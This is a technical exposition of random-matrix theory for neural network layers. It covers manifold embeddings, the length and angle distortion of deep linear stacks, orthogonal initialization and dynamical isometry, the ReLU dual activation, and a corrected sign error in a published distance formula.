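Photographs of one object from every camera position form a curved surface in pixel space, with one dimension for each way the camera can move. Mathematicians call a smooth surface of this kind a manifold. Richard Baraniuk and Michael Wakin showed in 2009 that a random projection preserves distances on a $k$-dimensional manifold with a width proportional to $k$, but their bound still grew with the logarithm of $d$. Eftekhari and Wakin (2013), in *New Analysis of Manifold Embeddings and Signal Recovery from Compressive Measurements*, removed $d$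 and gave explicit constants. For $\varepsilon\le1/3$, a Gaussian layer with variance $1/N$ keeps every distance on the manifold within a fraction $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N\ge\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\max\!\Big(24k+2k\ln\frac{\sqrt k}{\tau\varepsilon^2}+\ln(2V^2),\;\ln\frac8\delta\Big).$$

Here $V$ is the manifold's volume, or its length if it is a curve. The reach $\tau$ is small if the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself. The reach of a circle is its radius. The theorem also assumes that $V$ is not too small compared with $\tau^k$.

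For a curve 100 times as long as its reach, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives a width of about 77,600 neurons, whether the curve lies in a thousand dimensions or a billion. Doubling the curve's length adds only about 2,500. The constants are probably far too large, so the formula is most useful for showing what the width depends on. Eftekhari and Wakin also plot a random projection of a curve of shifted pulses from 1,024 dimensions to three. The projection changes distances a good deal, but no two points of the curve land in the same place.

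Volume and reach are hard to measure for real data. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, instead studied randomly generated smooth manifolds, for which they could compute approximate bounds and check them against simulated distortions. Nobody can compute the Gaussian width of the set of natural photographs exactly. Preserving their geometry plausibly takes far fewer neurons than the pixel count suggests, but we can't calculate how many from these theorems.

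### Training

Gradient descent makes the weights depend on the training inputs. Let $e_i$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs on training input $x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ on the average loss over $n$ examples changes a linear layer to

$$W'=W-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e_ix_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad W'y=Wy-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\langle x_i,y\rangle .$$

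As in the earlier formula for a single neuron, the update changes the response to $y$ only through the inner products of $y$ with the training inputs.

A single update on one training example can break the guarantee. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target $t$, so that $e=Wx-t$. For $x=(3,4)$ and $\eta=1/25$, the update gives $W'x=t$ exactly. If the target has length 1, the output length drops from about 5 to 1, however many neurons the layer has. The output for the perpendicular input $(4,-3)$ still has length about 5.

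Something similar happens in networks with a nonlinearity. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) that the first gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network is nearly a rank-one matrix, so all neurons' weights move along almost the same direction in input space. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) gives that direction as the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Moniri and Hassani show in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) that, for wide networks of this type, the first step adds at most one singular value outside the initial range. With suitable step sizes, the second step can add several more, each for a direction the layer has learned. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar also find nearly low-rank gradients aligned with the data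 in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), without assuming that the weights and data are independent.

Fresh test inputs are still independent of the trained weights, but the proof also requires the weight distribution to be the same in every direction. Training breaks this symmetry because it changes the weights along the directions of the training inputs. Test images usually resemble training images, so they tend to have large components along those directions.

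If the weights have moved little, part of the guarantee survives. Write $W'=W+E$. Then for every input, including the training inputs,

$$\big|\,\|W'x\|-\|Wx\|\,\big|\le s_{\max}(E)\,\|x\| .$$

If the initial layer kept a set of distances within a fraction $\varepsilon$, the trained layer keeps them within $\varepsilon+s_{\max}(E)$, where $s_{\max}(E)$ is the largest singular value of the change $E$ in the weights. This is the right measure because the overall size of the change can be misleading. The root of the sum of all squared weights in the initial layer is about $\sqrt d$, or 28 for 784 inputs. Making the layer send one chosen training image to zero takes a rank-one change of size about 1, which is under 4% of the weights' overall size.

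Whether $s_{\max}(E)$ stays small depends on the scale of the network and the learning rate. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a setting in which a fixed number of gradient steps changes the weight matrix by an amount comparable to its largest singular value at initialization. By contrast, Ba and colleagues observe that in the scaling of the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks, the weights stay close to their starting values and the network learns no useful features. The bound on $E$ is therefore most informative for layers that training hardly changes.

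## Stacks of linear layers

A stack of $L$ linear layers computes $W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could do the same, so without activation functions, depth adds nothing to what a network can compute. But at random initialization, a deeper stack preserves lengths and angles less accurately, because every layer adds its own random error. Fifty layers of 1000 neurons distort the lengths of fixed inputs, and the angles between them, about as much as a single layer of 20 neurons.

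### Lengths

Each layer's weights are independent of the layers before it, so the vector it receives counts as a fixed input. By the chi-squared argument, a layer with $N_\ell$ neurons and weight variance $1/N_\ell$ multiplies the squared length by a random factor $R_\ell$ whose distribution is the same for every incoming vector. The factors are therefore independent, and

$$\frac{\|W_L\cdots W_1x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}R_\ell,\qquad R_\ell\sim\frac{\chi^2_{N_\ell}}{N_\ell}.$$

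Each factor has mean 1, so the expected squared length stays the same at any depth. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) calculates expected inner products from one layer to the next, and with this scaling they don't change either. But in a deep stack, the average is a poor predictor of the result for a typical draw of the weights.

Taking logarithms shows why. The variable $\ln R_\ell$ has variance of about $2/N_\ell$, but its mean is about $-1/N_\ell$ rather than zero, because a 10% decrease lowers the logarithm by more than a 10% increase raises it. The sum of many such terms is nearly normal. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

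$$\ln\frac{\|W_L\cdots W_1x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(-\frac\beta2,\;\beta\right),\qquad \beta=2\sum_{\ell=1}^L\frac1{N_\ell},$$

when depth and width grow together. Their theorem also covers non-Gaussian weights with a continuous, symmetric distribution and finite moments. For those, $\beta$ gains the term $(\kappa-3)q/N_1$, which is the kurtosis correction already found for a single layer. Only the first layer needs it, because later layers receive inputs that are spread over many neurons.

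The table applies the formula to layers of 1000 neurons.

| Layers | $\beta$ | Median ratio of squared lengths | Middle 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.92 to 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.51 to 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.023 to 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.000000007 to 0.29 |

With 1,000 layers, about three quarters of draws shorten the input. With 10,000 layers, only about 1% of draws lengthen it, and those few keep the average at 1.

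Because $\beta$ adds up the reciprocals of the widths, the narrowest layers contribute the most to it. In a stack of 24 linear layers that alternate between 3072 and 768 neurons, the two widths of the small transformer, the sum of $1/N_\ell$ is 0.0195, and the narrow layers account for four fifths of it. So the stack is about as inaccurate as one layer of 51 neurons. A final layer of 10 neurons, one for each digit in a digit recognizer, would add five times as much to $\beta$ as the other 24 layers together.

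These effects disappear in the infinite-width limit, because the ratio tends to 1 as the width grows at fixed depth. If the depth grows at fixed width instead, the ratio tends to 0 in almost every draw. Hanin and Nica's theorem covers the range in between, where $L/N$ matters. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) describes the output of a linear network in the same range. At fixed depth, a single output of a very wide network is Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. When the depth equals the width, the output is a Gaussian variable times an independent log-normal one, and the kurtosis rises to $3e^2$, or about 22, so most draws give small outputs and a few give very large ones.

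Very narrow networks shrink their inputs quickly. With two neurons per layer, $\ln R_\ell$ has mean $-0.577$, so ten layers typically reduce the squared length to about 0.3% of its original value. In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) prove that for fixed-width networks with the leaky ReLU activation $\max(t,\alpha t)$, the logarithm of the length, divided by the depth, converges to a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. Furstenberg and Kesten had established this in the 1960s for the linear case, where $\alpha=1$ and the activation is the identity.

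Kogler and colleagues propose scaling the weights so that the exponent is zero. For a linear layer of $N$ neurons, this means multiplying every weight by about $e^{1/(2N)}$, or 1.0005 at $N=1000$. The median length then no longer drifts, but the logarithm of the length still has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{L/(2N)}$. They therefore also suggest sampling on the order of $\sqrt L$ sets of weights and training the set whose output length is closest to 1.

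### Angles

The error in the cosine through a whole stack is easiest to follow with Fisher's transform $z$. Each layer shifts $z$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the current angle, and the shifts of different layers are independent. After $L$ layers, $z$ has taken a random walk of $L$ steps. As long as $L$ is much smaller than $N$, converting back gives

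$$\text{s.d.}(\rho_{\text{out}})\approx(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\frac LN}.$$

For 50 layers of 1000 neurons, this is 0.22 for perpendicular inputs, 0.14 at $\rho=0.6$ and 0.04 at $\rho=0.9$.

To keep the same accuracy, the width must therefore grow in proportion to the depth $L$. A single layer needs about 660 neurons to keep the cosine of two perpendicular inputs within 0.1 of zero with 99% probability. With fifty layers, each needs about 33,000. Applying the lemma separately to every layer would greatly overestimate the required width. That approach allows for errors that all point the same way, so each layer would have to stay within $\varepsilon/L$ and the width would have to grow like $L^2$. Because the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total grows only like $\sqrt L$.

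When the depth is comparable to the width or larger, the random walk acquires a direction. To see this, consider the determinant of the $2\times2$ table of inner products between $x$ and $y$, known as their Gram determinant:

$$\|x\|^2\|y\|^2-\langle x,y\rangle^2=\|x\|^2\|y\|^2\sin^2\theta .$$

This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. For $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ it is $625-225=400$, so the area is 20.

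As in the cotangent formula, a Gaussian layer multiplies the squared length of $x$ by $A^2/N$ and that of the part of $y$ perpendicular to $x$ by $B^2/N$, where $B^2$ has one degree of freedom fewer than $A^2$. So the layer multiplies the determinant by $A^2B^2/N^2$. The two squared lengths in the determinant are each multiplied by a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom, divided by $N$. If we take logarithms and subtract the expected changes in the lengths, what remains is the change in the angle:

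$$\mathbb E\big[\ln\sin^2\theta_{\text{out}}\big]-\ln\sin^2\theta_{\text{in}}=\psi\!\Big(\frac{N-1}2\Big)-\psi\!\Big(\frac N2\Big)\approx-\frac1N .$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, which gives the mean logarithm of a chi-squared variable. The perpendicular part has one fewer degree of freedom than the whole vector, so it shrinks slightly faster.

Each layer lowers the average of $\ln\sin^2\theta$ by about $1/N$ at every angle, so $L$ layers lower it by about $L/N$. For two perpendicular inputs and layers of 1000 neurons, the geometric mean of $\sin\theta$ is 0.98 after 50 layers, 0.61 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 10,000. At the last value, the two outputs are about 0.4° from lying on a common line, though individual draws vary widely. Even a linear stack therefore collapses its inputs towards a common line once its depth far exceeds its width. ReLU networks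 collapse much sooner, as *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes.

A deep stack of linear layers collapses its inputs towards a line, and two outputs can end up on opposite sides of the origin. A very deep product is close to a matrix of rank one, which sends $x$ to $\langle v,x\rangle$ times a fixed vector. The direction of $v$ is uniformly random because the first layer's distribution is the same in all directions. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, their inner products with $v$ have the same sign with probability $1-\theta/180°$. So the outputs for $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, embedded in a higher-dimensional input space, point the same way in about 70% of draws and opposite ways in the rest.

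The same rate appears in the theory of random matrix products, where the Lyapunov exponents are the growth rates of the product's singular values. *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013) credits Charles Newman with the digamma formula for these exponents when the matrices are real Gaussian. The two largest exponents differ by about $1/(2N)$ per layer, the rate at which $\ln\sin\theta$ falls. According to *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015), the growth rates measured at depth $L$ should behave like independent Gaussian variables once the gaps between them are large compared with their fluctuations, which shrink like $1/\sqrt L$. For the two largest, the gap exceeds the fluctuations beyond a depth of around $2N$.

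Collapse also makes training harder. Each example changes a neuron's incoming weights by a multiple of the previous layer's output. If these outputs all lie on one line, every example moves the weights along that line. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) makes this argument for the last layer of both linear and ReLU networks, and concludes that training is difficult both because the gradients are small and because the direction of the steps is essentially random.

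### All directions at once

The results so far concern inputs chosen before the weights. For the best and worst directions we need the singular values of the whole product. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give their distribution for $L$ square Gaussian layers in the infinite-width limit. The largest squared singular value is

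$$s_{\max}^2=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}\approx eL .$$

One layer gives a squared stretch of 4, which matches the stretch of 2 found earlier for a square matrix. Ten layers give a squared stretch of $11^{11}/10^{10}\approx28.5$, or a stretch of about 5.3. Ten layers would stretch some vector by $2^{10}=1024$ if each layer's most-stretched output direction coincided with the next layer's most-stretched input direction, but independent layers almost never line up this way.

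The small singular values change far more. The table compares them with the typical error for a fixed input.

| Layers | Error in squared length, fixed input, $N=1000$ | Largest stretch | Median stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 14% | 5.3 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 32% | 11.7 | 0.00000003 |

After ten layers, half of the principal directions have shrunk to at most 3.3% of their original length, yet the squared length of a fixed input is typically off by only 14%, because the few large singular values make up for the many small ones. The squared singular values have variance $L$, compared with 1 for a single square layer, so the earlier averaging argument gives $2L/N$, which matches Hanin and Nica's $\beta$.

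The infinite-width formula assumes that the width is much larger than the depth. *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* (Hanin and Jiang, 2025) lets both grow at any relative rate. The squared singular values, raised to the power $1/L$, then become nearly uniform between 0 and 1 for Gaussian and many other weight distributions. In a deep stack, half of the squared singular values are therefore below roughly $2^{-L}$, which is already close to the medians in the table.

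### Dynamical isometry

The small singular values matter for training because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the transposed matrices, which have the same singular values. Where the ten-layer stack shrinks vectors along one direction to 3% of their length, backpropagation also shrinks the error signal along the corresponding direction to 3%. The early layers then learn very slowly from that part of the error, even though the length of a typical error vector hardly changes.

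Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, proposed a stricter condition called dynamical isometry. It requires the network's input-output derivative (the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input) to have as many singular values as possible near a common constant. Later work usually requires all of them to be near 1. For a linear network, this matrix is the product of the weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues noted the link to random projections, which also have to nearly preserve the lengths of a large set of vectors.

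Gaussian layers fail this condition at large depth, but random orthogonal matrices satisfy it exactly. A square matrix is orthogonal if $W^{\mathsf T}W=I$, which makes it an exact isometry. We can draw one uniformly at random by taking a Gaussian matrix and making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the stack preserves every length and angle at any depth, even for inputs chosen after the weights.

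With orthogonal initialization, the weights within a layer are no longer independent. A narrowing layer also still has a null space, so it cannot be an isometry, but the narrowing is then the only source of error. If a stack of wide orthogonal layers ends in a layer with a few outputs, the earlier layers add no error, and the last layer is a scaled projection onto a random subspace, the same kind of map that Johnson and Lindenstrauss used in 1984.

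Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers, with 1000 neurons per hidden layer, to classify handwritten digits. They tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of training steps grew with depth when the weights were independent and scaled to preserve the length of gradients, but levelled off when the weights were orthogonal. For 100 layers with independent weights, the typical error in a fixed input's squared length is only about 47%, according to the formula for $\beta$. So the stack roughly preserved lengths and still trained slowly, which supports their view that preserving typical lengths is necessary but not enough. The difference between the two initializations was modest at around six layers, a common depth at the time.

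### How width limits training

*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) turns this observation into theorems about gradient descent on the squared error. With orthogonal initial weights, a width that does not depend on $L$ is enough for the loss to fall to its minimum at an exponential rate. The required width depends on the number of outputs and on how unevenly the training inputs spread over their directions. With the best learning rate, each step shrinks the remaining loss by about the same factor as in a one-layer linear regression. The proof shows that the partial products, after scaling, remain near-isometries throughout training, with singular values between 0.9 and 1.1.

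A linear network with Gaussian initial weights needs a width nearly proportional to its depth $L$ to train quickly. If every width is at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between $0.4\|Y\|^2$ and $0.6\|Y\|^2$ for a number of steps exponential in $L^\gamma$, where $\|Y\|^2$ is the sum of the squared targets. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $0.5\|Y\|^2$, so the trained network has learned almost nothing in that time.

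The proof starts from the same product of chi-squared variables. The average of $\sqrt{R_\ell}$ is at most $1-0.1/N_\ell$, so the expected length of the output decays exponentially when the depth far exceeds the width. Hu and colleagues extend this from one input to all directions with a union bound over a finite set of points. The gradient for any layer contains the product of all the other layers, so it is exponentially small too. Gradient descent therefore takes exponentially many steps to leave the region where this is true. An earlier theorem by Simon Du and Wei Hu shows that Gaussian initialization works when the width exceeds a multiple of the depth, up to logarithmic factors, so the required width grows nearly linearly with depth.

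Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1000 and depths from 1 to 700 on 16 synthetic examples. With Gaussian weights, the minimum width needed for training to succeed grew roughly linearly with depth. With orthogonal weights, it was about the same at all depths.

The advantage of orthogonal weights depends on the nonlinearity. Pennington and colleagues showed that ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry even with orthogonal weights, since their largest squared singular value still grows like $eL$. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation that is nearly linear around zero, can come close if the signals stay small. In networks of 200 layers with 400 neurons each, trained to classify small colour images, orthogonal tanh networks of this kind learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The singular value calculations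 treated the activation's derivatives as independent of the weights. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, justified this approach for Gaussian weights and bounded activations.

The infinite-width limit cannot fully explain the advantage of orthogonal weights in training, because the neural tangent kernel in that limit is the same for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, therefore calculated the first correction for finite width. In tanh networks, the fluctuations of the signals grow linearly with depth when the weights are Gaussian, but to leading order do not depend on depth when the weights are orthogonal.

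The linear case explains the difference. Each Gaussian layer adds a variance proportional to $\mathbb E[g^4]-1=2$, where $g$ is a standard normal variable, which gives the 2 in $2L/N$. For orthogonal weights, the dependence between the entries changes the term to $\mathbb E[g^4]-3=0$. With tanh, the term is no longer exactly zero, but the fluctuations still level off. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived the corresponding formulas for the quantities that govern the first correction to training and found the same levelling off.

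## One layer with a nonlinearity

A wide random layer affects angles as predictably with a ReLU as without one, but the cosine similarity of the outputs no longer converges to that of the inputs. For two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the outputs of a random linear layer with 1000 neurons have a cosine similarity of about 0.600 ± 0.020. With a ReLU, it is about 0.678 ± 0.020, and adding neurons brings it closer to 0.678 rather than 0.6.

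The cosine still concentrates because the inner product of the two outputs is a sum over independent neurons. Neuron $j$ contributes $\sigma(z_j)\,\sigma(z'_j)$, where $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are its weighted sums for $x$ and $y$, and the average of many independent contributions is close to its expectation. The chi-squared distribution no longer describes the sum exactly, so proofs use more general tail bounds. Nachum and colleagues prove such a bound for every activation function that has a bounded slope and satisfies $\sigma(0) = 0$. Their theorem is about convolutional layers, but it applies to a fully connected layer if the input is treated as a single-pixel image with $d$ channels. For small errors in the inner product, the required width is of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, as in the linear case.

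### The dual activation

To find the expected inner product, take inputs $x$ and $y$ of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, and weights of variance $1/N$. A neuron's two weighted sums depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane of $x$ and $y$. That part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. Its direction $\varphi$ is uniformly random, and its squared length $r^2$ has mean $2/N$ and is independent of $\varphi$. If we measure $\varphi$ from $x$ towards $y$, the weighted sums are $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\cos(\varphi-\theta)$. Both are positive only when $\varphi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so one neuron contributes on average

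$$\frac2N\cdot\frac1{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi N}.$$

The integral follows from the identity $\cos\varphi\cos(\varphi-\theta)=\frac12[\cos\theta+\cos(2\varphi-\theta)]$. Summing over the neurons removes the $N$. At $\theta=0$ the sum is $1/2$, which is the expected squared length of each output. Dividing by it gives the value on which the output cosine concentrates:

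$$\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\hat\sigma(\rho)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

Inputs of other lengths give the same result, because scaling the input of a ReLU layer by a positive number scales its output by the same number. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) gave this function its name, the dual activation.

Cho and Saul (2009) had already derived the formula in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, as the inner product between the outputs of an infinitely wide layer. They used these inner products in support vector machines, which are classifiers that need only the inner products between examples, so they didn't have to draw any weights. When the task was to judge whether a rectangle in an image is wider than it is tall, their error rates ranged from 22.4% to 25.6%, depending on the activation function and the number of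 layers, compared with 24.0% for the standard Gaussian kernel. On this task, the altered geometry did not prevent the classifiers from performing about as well as they did with the Gaussian kernel.

The table gives the dual activation of the ReLU, with the standard deviation of the output cosine for 1000 neurons.

| Input cosine | Input angle | Output cosine | Output angle | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
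| −1 | 180° | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.109 | 83.7° | 0.013 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.318 | 71.4° | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.609 | 52.5° | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | 0.678 | 47.3° | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.910 | 24.6° | 0.0073 |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0° | 0 |

ReLU outputs are never negative, so two output vectors can't be more than 90° apart. Opposite inputs produce exactly perpendicular outputs whatever the random weights are, because each neuron gives a nonzero output for at most one of the two inputs.

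In terms of the angle, the dual activation is $\cos\theta+\psi(\theta)$, where

$$\psi(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

rises from 0 at $\theta=0$ to 1 at $\theta=180°$. The ReLU therefore raises every cosine below 1, and it raises small cosines by much more than large ones.

For nearly parallel inputs, the random error matters more than this shift. With 1000 neurons, the random error in the cosine exceeds the shift for all input angles below about 20°. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* gives a variance of about $8/N$ for $\ln\sin^2\theta_{\text{out}}$ at small angles, while the earlier formula for the angle gives $4/N$ for a linear layer. The variance doubles because nearly parallel inputs activate almost the same neurons, about half of the layer, and the ReLU leaves their values unchanged. The layer therefore acts on the pair like a linear layer of $N/2$ neurons. Simulations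 of 10,000 random networks with 1024 neurons per layer matched the paper's formulas closely.

### Lengths and the factor of 2

A ReLU layer with weight variance $1/N$ halves the expected squared length, and a variance of $2/N$ restores it. He initialization uses the same factor of 2. Cho and Saul include it in the definition of their kernel, so the inner product of an input with itself equals $\|x\|^2$.

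The restored length is less accurate than in a linear layer. If $g$ is a standard normal variable, the fourth moment of $\text{ReLU}(g)$ is $3/2$, so $2\,\text{ReLU}(g)^2$ has variance $4\cdot\frac32-1=5$, whereas $g^2$ has variance 2. With 1000 neurons, the squared length has a typical error of 7.1%, compared with 4.5% in a linear layer. A ReLU layer needs 2.5 times as many neurons to match the linear one.

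### Distances

The expected squared distance between the two outputs follows from the expected lengths and inner product. For weight variance $1/N$ it is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\text{ReLU}(Wx)-\text{ReLU}(Wy)\|^2=\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2-\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\psi(\theta).$$

For $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, this gives $10-25\times0.0775\approx8.06$. With variance $2/N$ it is 16.1, so the distance falls from 4.47 to about 4.02.

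We can also see without an integral why the angle-dependent term must be negative. Let $a$ and $b$ be a neuron's weighted sums for $x$ and $y$. The weight vectors $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, so we can average over pairs of neurons with opposite weights. If the neurons were linear, each pair would contribute $2(a-b)^2$ to the squared distance.

- If $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, one ReLU neuron of the pair passes on the full difference and the other outputs zero for both inputs. Together they contribute $(a-b)^2$.
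- If the signs differ, one neuron responds only to $x$ and the other only to $y$. They contribute $a^2+b^2$, which equals $(a-b)^2-2|ab|$.

The pair contributes at most half of what it would in a linear layer, and at least a quarter because $a^2+b^2\ge\frac12(a-b)^2$. On average, the layer therefore multiplies the squared distance by a factor between $1/4$ and $1/2$, or between $1/2$ and 1 after rescaling the weights to variance $2/N$.

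All the extra shrinkage comes from neurons that are active for one input and inactive for the other. The hyperplane perpendicular to a random weight vector separates two inputs with probability $\theta/\pi$, which is about 30% for the running pair. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) uses this fraction to study one-hidden-layer networks in which training changes only the hidden biases. The gradient then depends on an input only through the set of neurons it activates, so an update made for $x$ affects $y$ in proportion to the number of neurons active for both. If the starting biases are negligible, perpendicular inputs share half of their active neurons, so they still influence each other. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of neurons active for both inputs in a layer of 1000 neurons is within 5.2 percentage points of its expected value with 99% probability.

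The same picture shows why small distances survive. At a small angle, only a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the neurons separate the inputs. For unit inputs, their weighted sums are also close to zero, with a product $|ab|$ of order $\theta^2/N$. The loss is therefore of order $\theta^3$, and expanding the formula gives

$$\psi(\theta)\approx\frac{\theta^3}{3\pi},$$

while the squared distance between unit inputs is about $\theta^2$. After rescaling, the layer reduces the squared distance between inputs of equal length by 3.7% at 10°, 11% at 30°, 32% at 90° and 50% at 180°. Two inputs that point the same way but have different lengths lose nothing on average.

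### A disputed sign

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights: A Universal Classification Strategy?*, printed the distance formula with a plus sign in front of $\psi$. With that sign, the formula implies that distances shrink most between inputs at small angles to each other. Images of the same class usually lie at smaller angles to one another than images of different classes, so Giryes and colleagues concluded that a random network pulls images of the same class together more than images of different classes.

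Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, recalculated the expectation and found the minus sign. They traced the error to a missing factor of −2 in front of the integral. The minus sign reverses the conclusion, because large distances then shrink the most.

The two formulas are easy to check when $x$ is a unit vector and $y=-x$. For each neuron, $\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(-z)=z$, so the squared distance between the outputs is exactly $\|Wx\|^2$, which averages 1. Half the squared input distance is 2 and $\psi(180°)=1$, so the corrected formula gives $2-1=1$, while the printed one gives 3.

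The difference matters for classification. Suppose two images of the same class are 30° apart, two images of different classes are 90° apart, and all have length 1. The squared distance between classes is then 7.5 times the squared distance within a class. A wide ReLU layer reduces this ratio to 5.7, whereas the printed formula implies that it would rise to 8.9.

The original paper's theorem on angles also implies, by itself, that the sign should be minus, not plus. The theorem, which is correct and which Gulcu and Güngör accept, gives the output cosine as $\cos\theta+\psi(\theta)$, and for outputs of equal length, a larger cosine means a smaller distance.

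Gulcu and Güngör also re-examine the original experiments. In random networks applied to small colour images, the distance from an image to the nearest one of another class tended to shrink, while the distance to the farthest one of its own class tended to grow. They take this as support for the corrected formula. The support is weak, because these were convolutional networks with several layers and the theorem is about one fully connected layer, but the algebra is enough to establish the formula.

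In *Correction* (2020), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein agreed that the formula was wrong but argued that the error affects only one claim in their paper. The theorems on angles and on recovering inputs still hold. But the claim that fails is the one behind the paper's subtitle, and the bounds that follow from the formula also change. The paper had put the squared output distance between $1/2$ and 1 times the squared input distance, whereas Gulcu and Güngör prove a range from $1/4$ to $1/2$. Even after the correction, the 2021 survey by Ghojogh and colleagues reprinted the incorrect plus sign and the old bounds.

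Gulcu and Güngör consider the part of the original proof that controls random errors sound, and they reuse it for the corrected formula. This part applies Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound for sums of independent variables, to one pair of inputs. A union bound extends the result to a finite set of points, and an approximation argument extends it to every pair in a set $K$ inside the unit ball. A layer with on the order of $w(K)^4/\varepsilon^4$ neurons, where $w(K)$ is the Gaussian width of $K$, keeps all squared distances within $\varepsilon$ of the formula. A linear layer needs only on the order of $w(K)^2/\varepsilon^2$. Giryes and colleagues suspected that their dependence on the Gaussian width could be improved.

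### Other activation functions

For a general activation function, a power series shows what happens to the angles. Let $h_0(t)=1$, $h_1(t)=t$, $h_2(t)=(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on be the Hermite polynomials, scaled so that for a standard normal variable $g$ the mean of $h_j(g)h_k(g)$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Their generating function is

$$e^{st-s^2/2}=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{s^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(t).$$

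Now take two standard normal variables $g$ and $g'$ with correlation $\rho$. Multiplying the generating functions for $g$ and $g'$, with parameters $s$ and $s'$, and taking the expectation gives $e^{ss'\rho}$. Comparing coefficients shows that $\mathbb E[h_k(g)h_k(g')]=\rho^k$, while polynomials of different degree have a mean product of zero. If the weighted sums have variance 1 and the activation function is $\sigma=\sum_k a_kh_k$, then

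$$\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_{k\ge0}p_k\,\rho^k,\qquad p_k=\frac{a_k^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The weights $p_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. A layer that preserves every angle must have $\hat\sigma(\rho)=\rho$ for all $\rho$, which requires $p_1=1$ and therefore $\sigma(t)=a_1t$. So every nonlinear activation function changes some angles, however wide the layer is.

For the ReLU, the series begins

$$\hat\sigma(\rho)=\frac1\pi+\frac\rho2+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{24\pi}+\cdots$$

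The constant term $1/\pi$ is the cosine between the outputs of two perpendicular inputs. It arises because ReLU outputs have a positive mean, about 0.4 when the weighted sums have variance 1. Every output vector therefore has the same component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, which makes the outputs' directions more similar, much as a shared bias does.

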